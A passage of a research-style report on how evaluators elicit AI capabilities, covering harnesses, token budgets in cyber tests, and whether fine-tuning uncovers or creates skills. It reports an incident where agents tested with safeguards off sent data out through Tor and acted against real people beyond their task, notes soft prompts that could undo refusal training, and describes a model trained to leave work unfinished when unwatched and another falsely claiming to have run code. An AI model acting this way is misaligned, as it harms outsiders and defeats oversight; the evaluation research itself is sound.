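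The rise from 5% to 30% came from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 between the two versions, not from better prompts or tools. Only the last 8 points came from METR's own work on the agent, and the difference was not statistically significant, with margins of error of 6 points on either side of both 30% and 38%. Even those 8 points required some training, because the reward model was a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The weights of the model that proposed the actions stayed the same, but a customer without a fine-tuning service could not have built this verifier.

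METR concluded that evaluators should test a model already trained to follow instructions and act as an agent, because a base model may look far weaker. It also concluded that once a model has had competent training of this kind, dramatically increasing its capability is probably not easy. For comparison, OpenAI's post-training raised performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR called its evidence inconclusive and still expected substantial room for improvement.

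The study may have overstated the gains, because METR chose tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents, and its brief work on the base model's prompt may have left the 5% too low. It may also have understated them, because the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, skipped some obvious techniques, and used tasks similar to ones OpenAI had probably already trained its models to do. Dangerous tasks might be less similar to that training and leave more room for cheap improvements.

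The study also gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task, and success had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would have added little for the models of 2023. AISI has found that newer models can use far larger budgets, and tests on puzzle games have shown that a scaffold can make a much bigger difference than the 8 points METR found.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of machine reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model has to explore unfamiliar games, work out the rules and goals without instructions, and win in few moves. The benchmark does not measure any dangerous capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both for the same model and published on the same day.

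ARC Prize ran two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, at several levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it grows long.

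| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the score rose by 45 points between low and maximum effort. With the harness that used OpenAI's features, the model gained almost nothing from more reasoning. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games the model solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features.

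OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a likely reason in July. In the official harness at the time, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again. The oldest moves were also dropped once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this result.

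The gain was large because the Standard harness lacked something the model had relied on since training. METR's simple scaffold probably handicapped its model less, so better tools had less to restore. Once a good harness has removed such obstacles, further engineering should bring smaller gains.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares developers' models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features designed for it. For a dangerous capability, the higher score would usually be the relevant one, since OpenAI offers these settings to any customer who builds software on its models. A comparison between models still has to use the same harness for each. TNW notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness. Readers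 could not tell how much of that difference came from the new model.

### Cyber success and the token budget

AISI and Irregular, a security company, looked for a similar effect in tests of hacking skill. Each ran part of its private test sets with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. Until recently, larger budgets had rarely changed such results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), this appeared to change with models released from November 2025 onwards, which could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones.

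In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models. The tests covered only cyber tasks, and AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates.

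At the limit of 50 million tokens, these longer runs cost AISI only about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular suggests judging such attacks by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would cost about $2,000 per success. The cost per success usually falls at first as the token budget grows, because more runs have time to finish. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

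AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a small token budget hides their ability to do the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. For the most advanced models, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the estimated horizon also grew faster at the larger budget, doubling every 40 to 50 days compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

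More tokens do not help every model. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared, stopped improving well before the end, probably because it had reached the limit of its skill. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that, without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models succeed so often on its narrower tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. Evaluators then need harder tasks, because a larger budget gives them no more information.

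AISI built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator who limited runs to 2.5 million tokens would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

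The result is limited evidence about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Both models already succeeded every time, so any improvement would mean faster or cheaper attacks, or success against a better-defended network.

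### Giving a model an attacker's tools

A real attacker can search the web, download software and use online services. An evaluator who withholds those tools may underestimate what the attacker could do with the model, but a model that has them can also reach people and computers outside the test. AISI encountered this problem during a cyber evaluation in which it gave agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour to measure the models' underlying capabilities. AISI later reported that on 28 July 2026 its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

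AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that in a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

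Precautions such as turning off internet access can reduce what an evaluation elicits. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off. The models succeeded anyway, so the missing access did not change the verdict. If they had failed, AISI would not have known whether they lacked the skill or only the published research and software that an attacker could have downloaded.

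An evaluator can partly make up for the lack of internet access by copying useful documents and programs into a closed network before the test begins. But she has to guess what the model will need, and a capable agent may look for something she left out. Full internet access would remove the guesswork, but it would also expose outsiders to a model whose safeguards she has turned off.

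## Does fine-tuning uncover a capability or teach one?

A better prompt or another attempt does not change a model's weights, so a success is evidence about those weights. Fine-tuning does change them, so if a model fails a task before training and succeeds afterwards, the training may have made it use a skill it already had but rarely showed, or it may have taught it a new one.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the attempts that earn a high reward become more likely. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 67.4 to 82.0, so the training improved a skill the model clearly already had. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4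 rose from 0.0 to 7.6. The 0.0 is hard to interpret because the score reflects single attempts. A model that would succeed once in a thousand attempts and a model that would never succeed both score about zero.

Additional failed attempts lower the plausible upper limit on a model's success rate but never show that the rate is zero. If 1,000 independent attempts at a task all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. This uncertainty matters for misuse because a user might elicit a rare skill just by trying many times, whereas someone would have to teach the model a skill it lacks.

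### What a model can practically produce

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose separating the two cases by a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training capability elicitation if it changes only how often these behaviours occur, and capability creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. The word "practically" is essential because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens, including every correct answer, some tiny probability.

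Many researchers describe supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrations, as imitation, and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu argue that the method alone doesn't determine whether training uncovers a capability or teaches one. Demonstrations may come from a stronger model or a long search, and may contain solutions that the model being trained would never have found. Reinforcement learning may only increase the frequency of answers the model already gives occasionally.

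A formula shows how much that second effect can achieve. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and let R(x,y) be the reward for that response. The ideal result of training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

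Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model. Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The table applies the formula to four invented success rates.

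| Success rate before training | Success rate after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 45 million |

Before training, 50 attempts would probably have produced no successes in any of the four rows. After identical training, the first model succeeds nearly every time, while the last still almost always fails.

Real training may fall well short of these figures. If the model's chance of solving a problem is 1 in 10,000, an algorithm that samples eight answers on each pass would produce a correct one only about once in 1,250 passes, and it can't reward an answer that was never sampled. Training may also do better than the formula predicts. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easier problems may help with harder ones.

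Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if we treat the demonstrations as setting the reward. The implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of its probability in the demonstrations divided by its probability under the base model. If the base model almost never gives the response, the implied reward becomes very large. Li and Liu treat this as the point where reweighting no longer describes the training.

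### The four regimes

Li and Liu use accessible support to distinguish four regimes of training.

*Demonstration-covered elicitation* makes a behaviour more dependable when the base model already often produces it under ordinary sampling. Many improvements in formatting, style and following instructions are of this kind. A model that usually finds a software flaw but sometimes buries it in a long commentary would need only this kind of training.

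*Tail reweighting* makes a model's rare behaviour more frequent. Before training, the model seldom succeeds on a single attempt, but some successes appear among many attempts. As the table shows, training can then raise its score from near zero to near the maximum, a gain that is easy to mistake for a new capability. Evaluators can check for tail reweighting by testing whether the base model already succeeds when given more attempts.

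*Barrier-crossing discovery* involves behaviour that depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole task in about one attempt in 10 billion, so a reward for complete solutions would have almost nothing to reinforce. But if an outside process checked each step and saved the progress, the model would need only about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Search, partial credit and tools that report intermediate results can all do this.

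*Unsupported behaviour* appears in neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts, so training has no examples of it to copy or reward. Li and Liu stress that such behaviour is unreachable only for a given model, budget and training process. Better original training or new data may make it reachable.

Li and Liu call accessible support a diagnostic concept and say it has no unique estimator. Which regime applies depends on the budget, as does any claim about what a model can do. A capability with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 is within reach of someone who can run 10,000 attempts and check them automatically, but not of someone who can run only ten. Two evaluators may therefore disagree about whether training created a capability solely because they assumed different budgets.

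### Base models that overtake their trained versions

One way to apply this idea is to train a model, then give the original many attempts at the problems that only the trained version seems to solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and supplies the reward. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and problems with images.

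The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts gradually fell.

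A base model might reach a correct number by a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved, but only rarely, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are less likely in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests, and the results there followed the same pattern.

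Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Their comparison of success rates better supports the narrower claim that this training mostly made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the base model's own most probable ones, but they tested this on only two problems.

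The trained models must have lost the ability to solve some problems because of features of real training that the reweighting formula leaves out, such as the small number of answers sampled and the weights shared across all problems. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ideal reweighting would raise the success rate on every problem that the base model could sometimes solve, so the trained model would do at least as well as the base model at every number of attempts.

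Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested. The smaller model probably learned methods from the demonstrations that it could not readily have found on its own. This supports Li and Liu's view that the source of the training data matters more than whether researchers call the training imitation or discovery.

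### Longer training and harder problems

Later in 2025, Liu and colleagues reported gains beyond the base model with ProRL, a much longer form of this training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's results on puzzles that the base model handled poorly as the main evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a more mixed result, in which capabilities kept expanding on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

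Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop ProRL, tested the ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. In most comparisons, they gave each model 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model had never solved and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics.

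Some of the most impressive gains were amplification of abilities the base model already had. On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. But on three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tested.

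Chance can affect these counts. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt, there is about a 37% chance that it fails all of 1,000 attempts. Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses may therefore be questions whose success rates barely changed. Chance alone would not easily produce so many more losses than gains, but a single newly solved question is still weak evidence of a new capability.

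Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark to make such gains easier to see. They started with more than 50,000 competition problems at high-school level and kept 181 correct, clearly stated ones that at least one of the small open models they tested had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that no base model had solved. Stronger models could solve these problems, so they were not impossible or misprinted. ProRL and other models trained with reinforcement learning did poorly on them, even with 1,024 attempts.

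A controlled experiment by Sun and colleagues is the clearest evidence on the other side. They adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a new syntax, so the model could not have seen solutions in its original training. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because no program passed all the tests, so none earned a reward.

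Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This moved the model closer to working programs, but its rate of complete success stayed below 1%. Next, they rewarded only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about 450 more training steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In separate experiments, they trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. These models could handle some harder problems and new combinations of skills, but did worst on problems that required a different kind of strategy.

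The success on the sorting puzzles fits barrier-crossing discovery well. Partial credit let the training process distinguish better failed programs from worse ones without supplying any solutions. The original model might still have solved a puzzle once in a million attempts. But a user with a realistic budget could not have obtained solutions from it, and could easily obtain them from the trained model, so on Li and Liu's definition the training created the capability.

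### The dispute in 2026

Several studies from 2026 suggest that both sides were measuring real effects. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem on every pass. A noticeable number of the problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even when its overall score falls.

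They explain the losses with the pass@k formula. When the success rate on a single attempt is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, so it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on a few solutions and make others less likely. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the problems, the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

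Chen and colleagues next trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, problems with no successes gave no training signal, because their algorithm learned only from differences in reward between attempts. Chen and colleagues instead penalised every wrong answer, which shifted probability from the model's usual mistakes to all other answers.

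However, eight failures are not strong evidence that the model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so training may have produced much of this gain by making rare successes more common. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 by at most 0.4 points on three of four benchmarks. It added 10 points on the fourth, AIME 2025, but that is only three more problems solved out of 30.

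Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. They divided training problems by how often a model with 3 billion parameters solved them, then trained separate copies of it on the easy problems, the hard ones and the full set. The table gives the percentage of test problems each copy solved within 128 attempts.

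| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

The differences from the original model after training on hard problems are too small to show much on their own. Nguyen and colleagues got a more informative result when they continued that training four times as long. The model solved more and more of the problems that the original had never solved, but it also forgot easier ones, and its overall score fell. This may explain why the most convincing gains come from unfamiliar puzzles. A model that could solve few of them to begin with has little to forget, so its new successes outweigh its losses.

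Not all reports of a higher pass@k bear on the dispute. *Composition-RL* (2026) finds consistent gains and concludes that its training broadens the set of solvable problems, but it allows at most 32 attempts per problem. In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often needed more than that to match their trained versions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the better criterion of whether previously unsolved problems become solvable within the same large number of attempts.

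The evidence still supports the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on familiar kinds of problems, mostly makes a model's existing successes more reliable. The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting point, is now hard to defend. Developers should be most cautious about dangerous capabilities for which an attacker could reward partial progress, which is usually much easier for software than for laboratory work.

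### Changes inside the network

Researchers can't tell from success rates whether the original weights contained a working method that the model rarely used, so they have begun to compare the internals of networks before and after fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how far training had moved several published models from their starting points by checking whether a linear extrapolation from the original network could predict the trained model's outputs. This should work only if training made small adjustments to what was already there. On their measure of mismatch, where zero is a perfect prediction, the four models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 0.04 and 0.13, while two models trained on demonstrations scored 12.7 and 17.9. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal patterns of activity much less than training on demonstrations did.

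These results are consistent with uncovering a capability, but the models differed in their starting points and training data, so some of the contrast may come from how much training each received rather than the method. A small internal change also doesn't prove that the skill was there before, because it might connect two existing abilities that the model had never combined. Nguyen and colleagues found that the linear prediction began to fail during long training on hard problems, when the model was also learning to solve new ones.

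Other evidence from inside models is divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves a model's behaviour by changing its final choice of outputs, not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. If so, the training improved the model's use of information it already had.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports some evidence that fine-tuning can teach a capability. The researchers tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could link to particular kinds of reasoning. Most of the features that training strengthened were already in the base model, but 13 had reasoning scores close to zero early in training and clearly positive ones by the end. The researchers think reinforcement learning created these 13 features. However, a feature could also score near zero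 if the model already had it but didn't use it for reasoning.

Fine-tuning could both uncover and teach a complex skill, because such a skill has many parts. Training could build a few new parts, strengthen others and leave most unchanged. The question of whether the whole skill was already "in the weights" may then have no yes-or-no answer, even for an evaluator who understood the network perfectly.

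### Twenty-nine examples and the size of the model

If a model improves a lot after fine-tuning on very little data, the data probably did not contain the whole skill. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* applies this reasoning to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, each fine-tuned on as few as 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting similar solutions they had not been trained on.

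The 29 solutions probably did not teach the largest model the mathematics it used on other problems. More plausibly, they showed it a way of working, such as reasoning at length before answering, that let it use what it had already learned. The smaller models apparently learned to predict the style but lacked the knowledge or skill to benefit from it.

The largest model might instead have done better because it had more weights to adjust. To test this, the researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only a tiny addition to the network, with 0.03% as many weights as full training would adjust. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially, so extra training capacity is an unlikely explanation.

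It does not rule out that large models learn faster. A skilled mathematician may need only two examples to learn a technique that is new to her, when two would not be enough for a beginner. The researchers say only that general reasoning may already be *partially* latent in larger models, which is a reasonable reading of their results. Li and Liu's definition can settle the question only if someone also measures how often the original 32-billion-parameter model succeeds over many attempts.

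The dependence on size limits what evaluators can learn from small models. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments described here used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them tested mathematics, puzzles or other tasks that pose no direct danger. If a developer fine-tunes a small model on a few dozen examples and sees no gain in a dangerous skill, she has learned little about a larger model from the same family. She needs to repeat the training on the larger model, where the same examples may have a much greater effect.

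## Can the distance to a capability be measured?

When 29 worked solutions greatly improve a model's mathematics, the model was probably already close to having the skill. Evaluators would like to express that distance as a number they can compare across skills. Li and Liu give no single way to estimate accessible support, but researchers have proposed more concrete measures: the number of vectors a model needs in its prompt, the number of weights that training has to change, and the bits of information the model absorbs from its examples.

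### Vectors in a soft prompt

A language model first converts each token in a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An ordinary user can supply only the vectors that stand for real tokens. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, lets an optimisation program choose any numbers. The resulting vectors are called a soft prompt, and they usually match no text that anyone could type.

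The evaluator inserts a fixed number of these vectors into the model's input and runs the model on a training example. She calculates the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The program works out how each number in the vectors affected the loss, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and moves on to more examples. The model's weights stay fixed. Nordby prefers soft prompts to fine-tuning for this purpose because changing the weights might introduce capabilities that the original model lacked.

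The distance from a model M to a behaviour is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a target T:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

Here D is the training data, and L(M, D, n) is the loss after optimising n vectors. The behaviour is very easy to reach if one vector is enough, but the model may not support it through its prompt if no number of vectors is enough.

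One of Nordby's tests required a model to repeat a short string indefinitely. The table gives the loss for a model with 70 million parameters.

| String to repeat | No vectors | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Five tokens | 14.6 | 5.22 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Nine tokens | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |

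A loss of 13.3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 600,000. With 64 vectors, that probability rose to about 99.5%. If the target is a loss of 0.1, the one-token string is two to four vectors away and the nine-token string is 17 to 64 away. These distances are ranges because Nordby tried only the sizes in the table.

The five-token string doesn't fit this pattern. At a target of 2, it is closer than the nine-token string, as expected, but at a target of 0.1 it is further away, because even 64 vectors left the loss at 0.32. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and thinks better settings and more compute would very likely have fixed it. The measured distance is therefore only an upper bound on the true distance, and the choice of target can change which of two behaviours looks closer.

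Many tasks have no obvious target. For these, Nordby looks for the point of saturation, the smallest n at which one more vector reduces the loss by no more than a small amount ε:

L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε

Nordby's printed formula subtracts the losses in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since any fall in loss would then satisfy it.

The loss can saturate, or stop improving, long before a model can do anything useful. When Nordby trained soft prompts on records of chess games, the loss of the 70-million-parameter model fell from 2.99 with no vectors to 0.994 with 512, and 1,024 vectors brought no further improvement. The distance to saturation was therefore about 512 vectors, but the model had not learned to play chess. Even the larger model that gave the best result often made illegal moves. Nordby suspects that the prompts had repurposed unrelated parts of the network for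 surface features such as move notation. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill should therefore set a target for success at the task itself.

Soft prompts may be better suited to testing how firmly later training suppresses earlier behaviour. Nordby used them to push the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, back towards plain text prediction. The chat version started with a slightly higher loss than the original, and giving each model a soft prompt of 64 vectors closed about two-thirds of the gap. A developer could use the same method to estimate how easily a prompt might undo refusal training.

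A vector is not a standard unit, though. Each one contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and larger models generally use longer vectors. If a large model needs four vectors and a small one needs 16, some of the difference may come from how much information each vector can hold.

### Weights that training has to change

Another approach allows the weights to change but limits how many. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, choose a small number of parameters at random and train only those. They then compare the result with full fine-tuning:

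share of gap recovered = (score after limited training − original score) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a score of 60% recovers half the gap. Donoway, Joren and colleagues found that training as few as 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to 50% of the gap, and that thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several kinds of task, model sizes and model families. The counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same gain with fewer.

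The idea developed from earlier work on why fine-tuning needs so little data. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta trained 200 numbers, each of which shifted many of a model's weights at once in a random pattern. The model reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning. This is an easier standard than closing 90% of the gap. In the example above, 90% of the fully fine-tuned score is 72%, which closes only 80% of the gap.

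Six years later, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues reduced the count much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 parameters raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase of plain text.

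School mathematics cannot fit into 26 bytes, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training had to change only its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. Each of the 13 numbers controlled a fixed pattern of changes derived from the model's own weights, so a count of these numbers is not comparable with a count of randomly chosen weights.

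Even with the same way of measuring distance, the parameter count varies a great deal with the type of training and the model. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions instead of reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters brought the score to only 83%, and training 120 brought it to 84%. They think demonstrations are less efficient because the model has to learn irrelevant details of each solution along with the useful ones. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

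Harder tasks may need more parameters too. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) compares two versions of a small image classifier with almost the same number of parameters. The version that distinguished 100 kinds of image needed more trainable dimensions than the version that distinguished ten. In these experiments, learning succeeded abruptly once there were enough dimensions. The networks were tiny, and the researchers warn against applying their one language-model result to large language models.

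A count of 1,000 parameters is therefore hard to interpret until we know how many the same model needs for other behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) build such comparisons into their method. They add a small set of trainable weights to a model, train a random fraction of them on examples of a behaviour, and divide the resulting score by the score after training all of them.

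Their clearest result concerns Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. Other researchers had searched a very large number of prompts and found some that led the model to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that led it to lash out at a user or recommend hard drugs. When Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained 5% of the added weights on each behaviour, the model recovered 64% of its full-training score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two. The difference disappeared when they trained all the added weights, because the model learned all three behaviours, and when they trained too few, because it learned none.

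The comparison shows how close each behaviour was, but all three concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model of this size can certainly write an angry reply. Kane and colleagues did not test whether their method can distinguish a skill that a model has from one that it lacks. The method also missed a behaviour that they had trained into a model, which was to leave tasks unfinished when its instructions implied that nobody would check its work. That model struggled to learn the same behaviour from examples that showed it openly when only 5% of its parameters could change. They have not established how often the method misses hidden behaviours or reports ones that aren't there.

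### Bits absorbed from the examples

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the useful information that a model takes from its training examples. It expresses the loss in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.1 bits when p is 93%.

The loss on an answer is also the length of the message needed to send it to someone who has the same model. Suppose Alice has a set of questions and answers, and Bob has the questions and an identical copy of her model. Alice sends the first answer, and they both train their copies on it. The second answer should then need a slightly shorter message, because both copies predict it better. Once Alice has sent all n answers, the total message length is the sum of the losses on each answer just before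 training on it.

Part of that cost was unavoidable, because even the trained model cannot predict every answer with certainty. Excess description length (EDL) removes this part by subtracting what n new answers would cost after training:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

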